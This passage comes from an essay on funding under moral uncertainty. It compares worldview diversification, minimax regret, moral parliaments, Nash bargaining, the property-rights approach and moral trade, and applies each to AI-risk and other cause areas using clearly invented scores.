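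Stronger opposition between projects could waste the whole budget. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A scored −100 on the suffering-focused view, and that the suffering-focused share paid for a campaign against settling space that scored 100 on that view and −100 on the total view. With equal shares, the portfolio would score zero on both views. Spending everything on C (incident reporting) would score better, at 10 and 5, although C was the weakest option by almost every other test. The people in charge of the two shares would have good reason to agree on a different plan, which would be a form of moral trade. Without such an agreement, a screen does better than separate shares when the best projects on different views undo each other.

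### Whether fixed shares waste money

In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Nuño Sempere objects to giving each cause a set amount of money every year. Every such decision implies how much one cause's results are worth in terms of another's, and the implied values change as opportunities change.

An invented example shows the problem. In the first year, the last million dollars a funder spends on AI risk buys 2 units of progress, while another million for animal welfare would have bought 6. The funder is acting as if a unit of AI progress were worth at least three units of animal progress. In the second year the opportunities are reversed, and the funder is acting as if a unit of AI progress were worth at most a third of a unit of animal progress. If it had moved a million dollars from AI to animals in the first year and a million back in the second, it would have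 ended with four more units of each. That outcome is better on any view that values either kind of progress and objects to neither.

One reply is that the same gain is available without any transfer between causes. If the AI programme had saved a million dollars from its first year for its second, and the animal programme had borrowed a million against its second year, each would again have gained four units. The loss comes from fixing the yearly amounts, and would also occur in a funder with only one worldview.

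Lending between worldviews is riskier. Staff who work on AI risk may become more alarmed every year and borrow from the animal budget each time, promising to repay it when their alarm subsides. But the separate budgets exist to protect animal work in case the worry about AI turns out to be badly mistaken. Stability also matters to grantees, since it is hard to build an animal charity whose funding falls from $100 million to $20 million one year and rises to $300 million the next.

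Sempere would prefer the funder to estimate how much it values results in different areas and then equalise returns across causes and years. He also considered setting an exchange rate between worldviews by bargaining, but thought the rate would depend on arbitrary things such as negotiating skill. He concedes that nobody can yet make the estimates he wants. He considers estimation methods fairly advanced for global health, new for animal welfare and very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future. He thinks improving them would cost less than $10 million, which is little for a foundation with tens of billions of dollars.

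Sempere's opponents doubt that there is a definite exchange rate to estimate, because someone with several conflicting value systems may have no single best way of combining them. Sempere found that hard to believe of a funder whose money came from essentially one donor. He also argued that fixed shares can have absurd results, since if all animals but one koala died, the koala would get the entire animal budget. The reply is that budgets should follow moral views, not causes. A view that values animals usually values people too, so staff following it would spend the money elsewhere.

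The objection is strongest against a funder that never changes its shares, but Coefficient Giving does. Its spending on technical AI safety more than tripled in a year. The 2018 update also considered agreements that would give long-term work more money if the risk of civilisational collapse rose above one level, and less if it fell below another.

### The case from minimax regret

Minimax regret, the rule of minimizing the worst possible loss, provides a formal argument for dividing money between worldviews. The argument doesn't depend on diminishing returns or on any bargain between the worldviews.

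Suppose a donor is dividing her budget between two causes, and the good each does is proportional to the money it receives. She would not diversify if she knew how much good each cause did per dollar, or even if she only had probabilities for those amounts. She would give everything to the better cause in the first case, and to the one with the higher expected good per dollar in the second.

Now suppose she knows only that *a* lies between 0 and some upper limit *a*ₘ, and *b* between 0 and *b*ₘ. The worst case for money spent on A is that A is worthless and B is as good as it could be, which gives a regret of *x* × *b*ₘ. The worst case for money spent on B gives (1 − *x*) × *a*ₘ. Raising *x* increases one of these and lowers the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

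*x* = *a*ₘ ÷ (*a*ₘ + *b*ₘ)

Each cause therefore gets money in proportion to the most good it could do. If AI risk work could do 0 to 30 units of good per dollar and global health work 0 to 10, AI gets 75% of the budget and the worst regret is 7.5. Giving everything to AI would risk a regret of 10, and giving everything to health would risk 30. If AI work were certain to do more good than health work ever could, the rule would give health nothing.

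The main difficulty is that people have to guess the upper limits. Raising AI's limit from 30 to 90 moves its share from 75% to 90%, even if nobody thinks the new figure is at all likely. Because the rule ignores probabilities, advocates can increase their cause's share by claiming a higher limit.

A milder version replaces the focus on worst cases with risk aversion, so each extra unit of good counts for less the more good the donor has already done. In simulations of such a donor, putting all the money into the cause with the highest expected value is most often the right choice, but the errors are large when it is wrong. Dividing the money in proportion to one's best guess about each cause is closer to the ideal on average, measured by squared error.

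Risk aversion is easy to justify when a person is spending on herself, since a tenth apple pleases her less than the first, but harder to justify when the money is for others. Suppose a donor can either take a 60% chance of helping two people or help one of them for certain, chosen by a coin toss. A sufficiently risk-averse donor takes the certain option, but both people would prefer the gamble because it gives each of them a 60% chance of help instead of 50%.

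### Redrawing the worldviews

Chappell (2024), in *EA "Worldviews" Need Rethinking*, supports diversification but criticises the usual division of worldviews into helping people today, helping animals today and improving the long-term future. He thinks a worldview that counts only present humans has weak foundations because it depends on ignoring animals or future people, neither of which he finds very plausible. He would divide the money among reducing suffering, reliably building up humanity's capacities, and long shots with very large potential benefits. The choice among them would depend on how far to trust speculative calculations, and on how the full value of improving human lives, including later effects, compares with the value of relieving suffering.

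Global health would keep its own budget under this scheme, on the grounds that healthy people go on to help others. Work that does little for people's future capacity to help others, such as end-of-life care, would have to compete with animal welfare for funding.

Critics replied that this would change giving far more than Chappell expected. A funder trying to build capacity might favour people likely to be more productive over those in extreme poverty, and might spend heavily on raising birth rates. Others said that many donors value saving a life for its own sake, and that Chappell was imposing one worldview on a movement that has room for many. Chappell answered that extreme poverty may still offer the cheapest gains in capacity, and that a funder has to decide which worldviews deserve money that it could spend elsewhere.

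For AI risk, the proposal would divide funding less by moral view. Preventing extinction from AI and preventing astronomical suffering caused by AI would both be grouped with the long shots, although the two goals can conflict. The suffering budget would go to people who doubt long shots. Someone with a suffering-focused view who accepts speculative reasoning, as Gloor does, would have no separate share and would have to argue for B within a budget that also funds A.

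*The train to crazy town* (Chappell, 2026) describes diversification as the right policy for people who reason imperfectly, even if an ideal reasoner would maximise expected choiceworthiness. Chappell admits that the size of each share is partly arbitrary and calls this a real drawback.

### Where the AI money goes

Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025. Of this, $157 million went to technical AI safety through more than 200 grants, up from $46 million in 2024. That is less than 16% of the total, but it excludes other AI work, such as governance. According to GiveWell, Coefficient Giving's board approved $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 on December 8, 2025. By July 2026 it had pledged $1 billion (GiveWell, *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026), more than twice what GiveWell granted in all of 2025.

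Coefficient Giving says it has no precise formula for balancing worldviews, and Berger writes that some budget choices between them remain zero-sum. In 2018, Karnofsky expected at least half of all available money to go to the long-term future and about 10% to straightforward charity of the kind GiveWell recommends. He planned for staff to write down their preferred splits, discuss the differences and summarise them. The donors behind Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied the money, would then decide. Good Ventures is still the largest source of money, although other donors gave more than $200 million in 2025.

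Within AI risk, the diversification is mostly about facts and methods. Berger says the organisation spreads its AI grants to support work that seems good "across many different futures", and that it has no single theory of how to make AI go well. Such a portfolio protects against being wrong about how soon powerful AI will arrive or which kind of research will succeed, but not against being wrong about whether a large future is desirable.

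That question dropped out in the 2018 update, when Karnofsky merged the long-term worldview that counts animals with the one that counts only humans. He thought both could use the same measure, the odds that civilisation reaches an enlightened, empowered and robust state. He noted that someone might instead devote everything to preventing a vast future filled with suffering, but judged that "a much narrower target to hit" than preventing extinction. Gloor, who recommends looking for ways to guard against the worst failures of AI, would probably dispute this judgment about what money can achieve.

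How much this matters depends on one's worldview. Preventing a catastrophe that would kill everyone is good for people alive now and also good on the total view, so the AI budget serves two of the worldviews in the illustrative table. A suffering-focused donor would also value Coefficient Giving's animal grants, which have improved the lives of more than 3 billion farm animals. But if she thinks most of the suffering at stake lies in the far future, improving conditions on today's farms does little to offset the risk that AI work makes that future worse. None of the four worldviews provides an AI budget for her view.

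## Moral parliaments and bargaining between moral views

Separate budgets work badly when projects funded from one undo projects funded from another. A donor can avoid this by imagining that supporters of her moral views must agree on one plan for all the money. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the best-known version of this idea, the moral parliament. Each moral view gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the donor's credence in it, so a view with credence 0.3 gets 30 of 100 seats. The delegates negotiate and vote, and the donor carries out their decision.

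A small party in a moral parliament usually loses the vote, whereas the view it represents could block a project under a robustness screen. But the party can trade its support on other issues for help on the ones it cares about most.

To get a definite answer from the model, a donor needs to know what deal the delegates would reach. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) offers a way to work this out using bargaining theory, the part of economics that studies how people divide the gains from an agreement.

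### The Nash rule

They use a rule that the mathematician John Nash devised for bargaining between people. Every option has a score on each view. Each view also has a disagreement score, which represents the result if the negotiations fail. The rule selects the option that maximises the product

(score₁ − disagreement score₁)^*p*₁ × (score₂ − disagreement score₂)^*p*₂ × …

where *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the credences. Each bracket is the gain from agreement on one view. A donor can apply the rule without comparing stakes across views. If she multiplies every score on one view by ten, the product rises by the same factor for every option, and their order stays the same.

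Suppose a donor takes only the total view and the suffering-focused view seriously, and is dividing money between A (preventing extinction) and B (preventing large-scale cruelty and conflict) in the illustrative table. If she gives A a share *x* and B the rest, the plan scores 30 + 70*x* on the total view and 100 − 120*x* on the suffering-focused view. Let each view's disagreement score be the worse of its scores for A and B, which gives 30 and −20. The plan's gains over these scores are then 70*x* and 120(1 − *x*), respectively.

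With equal credences, the product is largest when the donor splits the money in half. The gains are then 35 and 60, which multiply to 2,100, while giving A either 40% or 60% of the money yields 2,016. The equal split scores 65 on the total view and 40 on the suffering-focused view. If her credences are 0.7 in the total view and 0.3 in the suffering-focused view, she gives 70% of the money to A under the rule, and the scores are 79 and 16.

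Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that the shares always match the credences in cases like this one, with two options and results proportional to spending. The outcome is then the same as under worldview diversification. The two methods differ when a third option is a good compromise. Suppose one option scores 1 on the first view and 0 on the second, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.7 on both. For any credences between 0.3 and 0.7, the Nash rule puts all the money into the third option. Separate budgets would fund only the two extremes and, with equal credences, would score 0.5 on each view.

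### The disagreement score as a partial veto

Each view can veto any deal that would leave it below its disagreement score, whereas a robustness screen sets the veto at the baseline. In the example above, the disagreement score on the suffering-focused view was −20, so a deal could do harm on that view. A donor with a credence of 0.9 in the total view would end up with the same plan as under separate budgets, a plan that scores −8 on the suffering-focused view.

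Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider basing the disagreement scores on a lottery, in which each view's favourite option wins with a probability equal to the credence in that view, or on the result of doing nothing. If the money stays unspent when bargaining fails, the disagreement score in the illustrative table is zero on both views. Every acceptable deal then does at least as well as the baseline on each view, and the Nash rule chooses among the portfolios that a screen would allow. The donor with a credence of 0.9 in the total view would give A about 71%, which scores 79.5 and 15 on the two views.

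For a donor with equal credences, the same change cuts A's share from a half to about a fifth, giving scores of 44 and 76. Her values are the same, but the delegates' bargaining positions have changed. On the total view, even spending everything on B is now 30 points better than failure, so delegates for that view have more to lose if bargaining fails. The suffering-focused delegates have less to lose, because on their view failure is now no worse than the baseline.

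The delegates are imaginary, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest choosing whichever disagreement point makes the theory's verdicts satisfactory. The donor can then move A's share from a fifth to a half by changing the disagreement point, without changing any score or credence.

### Jenny's two decisions

The most serious difficulty Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise comes from an example in which Jenny has two decisions to make. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million either to reducing extinction risk or to helping homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense morality. On the utilitarian theory, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, and the choice of charity matters far more. On the common-sense theory, helping the homeless is slightly better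 than reducing extinction risk, and the choice between killing one and letting two die matters far more.

| Jenny's options | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction work | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny applies the Nash rule to each decision separately, she tosses a fair coin both times. The four combinations are then equally likely, and her average score is zero on both theories. She has a one in four chance of killing someone and then funding the charity that does less good on the utilitarian theory, a combination that scores −9 on both theories. If she treats the decisions as a single choice among four options, the rule selects letting two die and funding extinction work, which scores 9 on both.

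Treating the decisions together clearly works better here. But nobody can plan every decision of a lifetime at once, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think that any choice of a smaller bundle would be arbitrary. Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids this difficulty, because it gives the same answer whether the decisions are treated together or separately, as long as the moral issues are independent.

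Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily settle both questions at once, so she should. By the same reasoning, a donor who approves grants one by one could be expected to choose a whole year's grants together. The reply gives a reason for stopping short of a lifetime plan, but they don't define what a person can decide, and the bargain depends on that. Bundling also changes the results of a screen, as it did for A and B.

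### Splitting the money or drawing lots

In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, James is dividing a charitable budget between reducing poverty and improving animal welfare, and doesn't know how to weigh one against the other. Many people in his position want to split the money, and the Nash rule seems to explain why, since it gives each cause a share equal to his credence in the view that favours it.

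However, the rule ranks splitting the money and drawing lots for all of it equally. If James has a credence of 0.7 in the view that favours reducing poverty, giving that cause 70% of his budget is as good, under the rule, as giving it a 70% chance of the whole budget. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be just as happy with the lottery. If they are right, the rule recommends splitting for the wrong reason.

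Maximising the Nash product is the same as maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithm of each view's gain. Because logarithms grow more and more slowly, the rule favours moderate gains on every view over a large gain on one of them. But each gain is an average over possible outcomes, so the rule is indifferent between an option that could turn out either wonderful or terrible on every view and one that is certain to be fairly good on every view, if each view's average gain is the same for both.

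In the illustrative table, a 70% chance of spending the whole budget on A has average scores of 79 and 16, the same as giving A 70% of the budget. But the lottery has a 70% chance of scoring −20 on the suffering-focused view, whereas the split is certain to score 16. That difference would matter to someone who wants to avoid harm on every view.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. In the version they published in 2024, they concluded that bargaining is neither obviously better nor clearly worse.

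### How a hopeless option can change the bargain

Adding a bad option shouldn't change a choice between good ones. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt test this with the example of Abdullah, who runs a grant programme and receives four applications. He divides his credence between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans.

| Application | All species count | Only humans count |
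|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease that also harms animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The migraine project is no better than any of the others on either view, so Abdullah should ignore it. But including it can change which project the Nash rule selects, depending on how the disagreement scores are set. With equal credences, and each view's disagreement score taken from the worst of the first three applications, the rule selects the disease project. If the migraine project also counts, the disagreement score on the all-species view falls from 10 to −50. Delegates for that view would then do much worse if bargaining broke down, and the rule selects the cash transfers.

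Averaging with Lockhart's rule for setting the scale has the same problem. With equal credences, it also switches from the disease project to the cash transfers when the migraine project is added. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that either method can solve the problem by ignoring options that are worse than some alternative on one view and no better on any other.

A screen doesn't need this repair. If zero in the table stands for unspent money, the cash transfers and the disease project pass whether or not anyone applies to inject rats. But Abdullah has to choose between those two, and the screen can't rank them.

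### Shares as property

Kaczmarek and colleagues start from the common practice of splitting donations. In their example, Torn Up, Jane is giving away her fortune and takes two moral theories seriously. One favours deworming pills for children far away, and the other favours local soup kitchens. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should divide the money in proportion to her credence in each theory, a principle they call Proportionality.

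Maximising expected choiceworthiness almost never recommends splitting money between charities in proportion to one's credence in the moral theories that favour them. Suppose Jane has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that favours deworming and 0.4 in one that favours soup kitchens, and each theory scores giving everything to its preferred charity at 500 and giving everything to the other at 100. Giving everything to deworming then has an expected score of 340, compared with 308 for a 60–40 split and 260 for giving everything to soup kitchens, so the approach recommends giving everything to deworming.

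Kaczmarek and colleagues think the comparison between moral uncertainty and uncertainty about facts fails, because a gambler can measure all her possible results in dollars, while many moral theories share no common unit. They also find it more natural to look for a good compromise between theories than for the best gamble.

The Moral Marketplace Theory gives each moral theory an imaginary representative who owns a share of the money equal to the credence in that theory. Representatives can spend their shares as they like, or make a deal if all of them gain from it. The proportional split is the disagreement point, meaning the outcome if they make no deal. The Nash bargaining solution sets the terms of any deal. Deals are most useful when the representatives' favourite projects cancel each other out, as when one would pay to raise the birth rate and another to lower it.

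If a donor has equal credence in all four views in the illustrative table, the representatives of the total view and the present-people view both choose A, the suffering-focused representative chooses B, and the pro-successor representative chooses D (protections for AI systems). So half the money goes to A and a quarter each to B and D. This plan scores about 61 on the total view, 30 on the suffering-focused view, 54 on the present-people view and 33 on the pro-successor view. No other plan raises one of these scores without lowering another, so the representatives have no deal to make. All four scores are positive, so the plan would pass a screen applied to the whole portfolio.

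The marketplace doesn't guarantee this. A representative can refuse any deal that changes how her share is spent, but she can't stop other representatives from funding work she thinks is harmful. If a suffering-focused representative owned only a tenth of the money and the rest went to A, she would again have to accept a score of −8.

Some choices involve nothing that can be divided among moral theories. In one of Kaczmarek and colleagues' cases, pushing a man named George in front of a runaway trolley would save two strangers, and the decision-maker has 0.1 credence in a theory that requires it and 0.9 in a theory that forbids it. One solution gives each representative a lottery ticket with a chance of winning equal to the credence in her theory, which leaves a 10% chance that George dies. One co-author finds this solution plausible, while another finds it "wildly unattractive". Another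 solution skips the lottery and selects the action most likely to win it, so George lives.

A legislator using the version without a lottery to vote on a single AI bill would usually follow the views that hold most of her credence. If views holding 60% of her credence favour the bill and no compromise is available, she votes for it. Under a screen, she would vote against the bill if even one listed view counted it as harmful.

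### Contracts over future decisions

Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* takes the market comparison further. Its imaginary owners, who represent moral theories, hold shares of a person's working hours as well as her money, and can trade one for the other. If one theory mainly calls for climate research and another for donations to global health, the second theory's representative can sell working hours to the first's. The person might then spend more of her career on climate research and give all her earnings to health charities.

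Owners can also make contracts about later decisions. In a simplified form of one of Lloyd's examples, a person has 100 units of money to spend this year and 100 next year. Project P is available only this year, project R only next year, and project Q in both years. She has equal credence in two views. Each unit spent on P, Q and R scores 10, 2 and 1 respectively on one view, and 1, 2 and 10 on the other. If each view's representative spends half of each year's money on her favourite available project, the total is 750 on both views. If they agree to spend everything on P this year and on R next year, the total is 1,100 on both.

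The same kind of contract would give Jenny the sensible result even if her two decisions came years apart. But to write it, the owners have to estimate which decisions she will face later in life, and Lloyd acknowledges that real applications become complicated.

Lloyd rejects the Nash rule because it gives less money to risk-averse views. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.6 in a view that favours health charities and 0.4 in one that favours future generations, and a lottery decides the outcome if the views' delegates fail to agree. If the health view is risk-averse, its delegate will accept a worse deal to avoid the chance of getting nothing. The Nash rule then gives health about half the money instead of 60%. He sees no reason why a view should get less money because it is risk-averse.

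His replacement ranks the acceptable deals from best to worst for each owner, then selects the deal whose lowest position in any owner's ranking is highest. Suppose one owner prefers X to Y to Z, another Z to Y to X, and a third Y to X to Z. The rule selects Y because nobody ranks it last. This is close to a veto on extreme outcomes, but the rule uses only the order of each owner's preferences, not their strength, so a deal that one owner detests could still win if every alternative were ranked last by somebody.

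Lloyd also considers what happens when the person changes her mind. If the owner of one view gives up money this year in exchange for control of next year's budget, and the person then comes to doubt that view, Lloyd thinks the owner's claim should shrink. This would help a funder that lets one worldview's budget borrow from another's, because the funder would not have to keep repaying a worldview its staff no longer found credible. But it would also make lending riskier, since a lender could lose its claim when the funder's opinions moved against it.

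### A parliament built in software

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built an online tool for running a moral parliament. Users choose moral views, decide how many delegates each one gets, and select a method for dividing money among charitable projects based on the delegates' judgments.

The tool describes each view with numbers from 0 to 1. Some represent how much weight the view gives to different kinds of beneficiary, such as humans, birds or shrimp, and to people alive now or in the future. Others represent the importance of preventing bad things compared with creating good ones, of happiness compared with justice, and of avoiding risk. The tool's Kantian view, for example, gives full weight to humans and none to other animals.

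It describes 19 hypothetical projects in matching terms, recording how much of each project's benefit goes to each kind of beneficiary and value. Each project also has probabilities of succeeding, failing or doing harm, and a scale, which is the amount of good it would do if it succeeded and all its effects were fully valued. A project's score on a view combines these numbers with the view's weights.

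To see what a real community might fund, Rethink Priorities filled a parliament with views modelled on a 2019 survey of effective altruists. Two thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of various kinds. The parliament divided money among nine projects: three in global health, three in animal welfare and three in global catastrophic risks, one of which was an AI project. The table below shows what the six methods funded and what a single view could block under each.

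| Method | How it chooses | What it funded | What one view can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Follows the view with the highest credence | Mainly catastrophic-risk projects | Nothing, unless it is the favourite |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Highest average score, weighted by credence | Shrimp welfare and AI | Nothing outright, but a very low score pulls down the average |
| Ranked choice voting | Eliminates the project with the fewest first choices until one has a majority | Shrimp welfare only | Nothing |
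| Approval voting | Picks the division of money that the most delegates approve | A mixture, with little for standard global health | Nothing |
| Moral Marketplace | Lets each view spend its share | A very wide mixture | Only changes to its own share |
| Nash bargaining | Starts from the marketplace shares and looks for better deals | Nearly the same as the marketplace | Any deal that departs from the shares |

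The last two methods gave similar results because the tool found few deals that every party preferred to spending separately. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a guide to the tool, suggests as a rule of thumb that views with different favourites should rarely agree on a compromise project unless each considers it at least half as good as its own favourite.

Under approval voting, delegates approve any division of money that gives them at least 80% of the value of their ideal one. Suppose the first three views in the illustrative table have equal credence and the donor is dividing her money between A and B. Delegates for the total and present-people views both approve any plan that gives A at least three quarters of the money, while suffering-focused delegates approve only plans that give A a sixth or less. Every plan that gives A at least three quarters therefore wins two thirds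 of the votes. Because approval voting ignores how strongly delegates object, it treats all these plans as equally good, even though on the suffering-focused view giving A 80% scores 4 and giving it 100% scores −20.

The guide also describes maximin, a rule that is closer to a screen. It selects the option whose lowest score across the views is highest. In the illustrative table this gives the same result as minimax regret, because the best score in every row is 100. Unlike a screen, maximin always selects an option, even if every option does harm on some view. Like minimax regret, it requires a common scale for the views and does not use credences.

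The results also depend on guesses about the projects. One of the nine, the Cassandra Fund, raises public awareness of threats to human survival to get safety laws passed. In a parliament that represented every view equally, it did poorly under expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting. When Rethink Priorities multiplied the fund's scale by ten, it became a favourite under the first two methods but still did poorly under approval voting. The larger scale didn't matter to delegates who value only people alive today, and approval voting counts only how many delegates approve of a project.

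The team found it hard to agree on the numbers even for invented projects. By raising the scale far enough, they could make a token arts charity the top choice on almost every view. The tool's results are therefore poor evidence about which real projects deserve money, but better evidence that the method affects the outcome, because all six results came from the same projects and delegates.

### Confidence in any one cause

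In *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization based on philosophical arguments*, Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, found that changing only the tool's method, with the credences and projects fixed, could send at least 75% of the money to any one of global health, animal welfare or catastrophic risks. He drew the broader conclusion that nobody should be confident that any of these causes, or any intervention within them, is the best use of money overall.

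Davis argues that the evidence for each method is weak. Philosophers mostly test methods by whether their implications seem acceptable, and people disagree about which implications are unacceptable. He compares this to a field of biology with ten rival explanations of the origin of life, decades of disagreement and little prospect of a decisive experiment. An outsider would have no good reason to put a credence much above 0.1 in any of the ten. He still thinks some choices are worse under every method, such as a charity that does the same work as another but less efficiently.

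Maximising expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining both have serious defenders, and they divided the money very differently. Some disagreement would therefore remain even if a donor discarded My Favourite Theory, which ignores everything except the most credible view, and ranked choice voting, which can eliminate a project that every delegate ranks second. A donor might reasonably discard both, so a critic could say that Davis overstates the disagreement by treating all the methods as serious candidates.

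Davis's argument also applies to robustness screens, since a screen is one more contested method for combining moral views. To avoid choosing between methods, a donor might fund only what every method would fund. In the nine-project comparison, that could only be the shrimp project, because ranked choice voting funded nothing else, but My Favourite Theory put most of its money into reducing catastrophic risks. Davis takes the uncertainty about methods as a reason to diversify, though he leaves a full defence of that for another occasion.

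## Moral trade between supporters with different values

A moral parliament settles a disagreement within one uncertain person. People who disagree with each other can also make agreements that leave both sides better off by their own standards. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views.

In the main example in Toby Ord's "Moral Trade", Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty, but he eats meat because he doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Victoria wouldn't have given that much for the poor alone, and Paul wouldn't have changed his diet for animals. Each makes a small sacrifice in return for something they value more,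 and neither has to change the other's mind.

Even direct opponents can trade. Suppose Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The two gifts would largely cancel out. If both think Oxfam does good work, both should prefer that the $2,000 go to Oxfam instead. They don't have to agree on how effective the campaigns are. If each thinks their own side's lobbyists are twice as effective as the other side's, each will see the two gifts together as equivalent to a single $500 gift to their own side. The trade still makes sense to both if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own lobbyists.

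### The same conflict inside one person

Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a similar conflict in a case they call Procreation. Jane is giving away her savings and has equal credence in total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that bringing people into existence is wrong. Her money could pay for a fertility programme that leads to two more births, or for a contraception programme that leads to two fewer pregnancies. If she gives half to each, the effects cancel out, which is no better than wasting the money. On either view, funding malaria nets would be better than nothing but worse than funding the programme that view favours.

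Imaginary representatives of the two views would not solve the problem by acting separately. Whatever the anti-natalist does with her half, the utilitarian does better by his own view if he funds fertility, and the reverse is also true. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this an Each-We Dilemma, because each party does the best it can individually but together they do worse. Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that Jane should give everything to malaria nets.

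Jane can carry out this compromise by writing one cheque, whereas two donors have to reach a deal and keep it. But two donors have a real default, which is what each would do without a deal. Ord points out that moral uncertainty within one person has no equivalent. This is why Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had to choose a disagreement point for their imaginary delegates. Real donors also don't need to doubt their own moral views. Their influence on the result depends on their money and whatever else they can offer, not on their credence in a moral view.

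### A trade over AI projects

Suppose two donors have equal sums to give. One holds the total view and funds A (preventing extinction), and the other holds a suffering-focused view and funds B (preventing large-scale cruelty and conflict). In the illustrative table's invented scores, their combined spending rates 65 on the total view and 40 on the suffering-focused view. Moving money between A and B cannot help both donors, since any change that raises one score lowers the other.

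The two supporters could also fund project E, alignment work chosen to avoid the worst outcomes, similar to the alignment work that Gloor rated strongly positive. Its invented scores are 80 on the total view and 70 on the suffering-focused view. She still prefers A and he still prefers B, but if both put all their money into E, the total-view score rises from 65 to 80 and the suffering-focused score rises from 40 to 70.

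E would pass a robustness screen because both its scores are positive. But if the two donors apply the screen to their joint spending, their existing combination of A and B also passes, so the screen gives neither of them a reason to look for E. The prospect of a trade does give them a reason, because a donor who finds a project the other values has something to bargain with.

Finding E is not enough, because each donor would gain by breaking the deal. The table below gives invented scores for each combination of choices, with the total view's score first and the suffering-focused view's second.

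| | He funds B | He funds E |
|---|---|---|
| She funds A | 65 and 40 | 90 and 25 |
| She funds E | 55 and 85 | 80 and 70 |

She scores 10 points more on her own view by funding A, whatever he does, and he scores 15 points more on his by funding B, whatever she does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, but both do worse if neither cooperates than if both do.

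### What the donors have to know about each other

The donors can find E only if each knows what the other values, and both have reasons to exaggerate. If she pretends that E scores only 60 on the total view, she can insist that the deal is worth making only if at least an eighth of the money goes to A. That would raise her true score from 80 to 82.5 and lower his from 70 to about 59. If she pretends that E scores only 40, no mixture of the projects will seem to benefit both, and the trade will fail. Ord warns that negotiation can waste a considerable part of the possible gain.

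Each donor also needs to know what the other would have done without the deal. Suppose he was going to fund E anyway. Then her score would have been 90 without the deal, and she loses 10 points by giving up A. Ord calls confidence about what the other party would have done counterfactual trust, and thinks the need for it is a bigger obstacle to moral trade than to ordinary trade. A shopper can be sure that the greengrocer wouldn't have given her the vegetables for nothing, but Victoria can't be sure that Paul wasn't about to give up meat, and Paul may not know himself. Contracts don't help, since no court can establish what someone would otherwise have done. Ord suggests keeping deals short and trading with people whose word is reliable. A funder's past grants would also help, because they show what it usually supports.

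Donors can check that both sides keep their promises by showing each other receipts. They can renew the deal each year, so that anyone who cheats loses the next year's trade. They can also deposit money with a third party and forfeit it if they break the agreement. Research is harder to check than donations. A receipt proves that a donor paid an alignment group, but not that the group concentrated on the worst outcomes.

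Some moral views make people better trading partners. Most forms of consequentialism imply that a person should break a deal if nobody will find out and breaking it does more good. Someone who believes in a strict duty to keep promises is easier to trust. Ord argues that such people have reasons to trade too, as long as a deal doesn't require them to do something they think is forbidden.

### Threats and rewards for bad behaviour

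Unlike a trade, which improves on what would have happened anyway, a threat makes the alternative worse. Suppose the suffering-focused donor tells the total-view donor that unless she gives in, he will fund a campaign against settling space that scores 100 on his view and −100 on hers. With equal sums, A and the campaign together score 0 on the total view and 40 on the suffering-focused view. He loses nothing by carrying out the threat, since funding B would also have left him at 40, but she loses 65 points. Under the threat, she would do better to let him direct all the money to B, which scores 30 on her view, though she would still be 35 points worse off than if he had never made it.

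A donor who kept to a robustness screen could not make this threat credibly, because the campaign is harmful on the total view, but the screen would not protect him from other people's threats.

Offers of trade can also reward bad behaviour. Ord gives the example of someone who thinks animals don't matter and starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He doubts that such incentives could make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if the offers did more harm than good. This is a good argument about voluntary offers but a poor one about threats, which harm their target whether or not she has ever offered anything.

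### Trades that people have tried

In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, several websites helped voters in different states swap votes. A supporter of Ralph Nader in a closely contested state could vote for Al Gore, while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. The Gore vote was then more likely to affect the result, and the Nader vote still counted towards the 5% he needed for federal funding. Thousands of people took part. Some sites closed for fear of prosecution, but a federal appeals court later ruled the swaps lawful.

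Repledge, a site launched before the 2012 election, was designed to match donations to the two main parties against each other and send the money to charity. It closed before it made any trades. Its founder had asked the Federal Election Commission for legal advice, but the commissioners split three to three. Ord knew of nothing that would stop someone from running a similar site for donations unrelated to elections.

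The clearest case of moral trade in AI risk is a 2019 agreement. The Effective Altruism Foundation, a charity that works to reduce risks of astronomical suffering, reported that people in the community who shared its focus had worked little with those focused on extinction until 2018, although both groups worried about AI. The foundation then worked with Nick Beckstead, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, on a pair of guidelines for writing about the long-term future.

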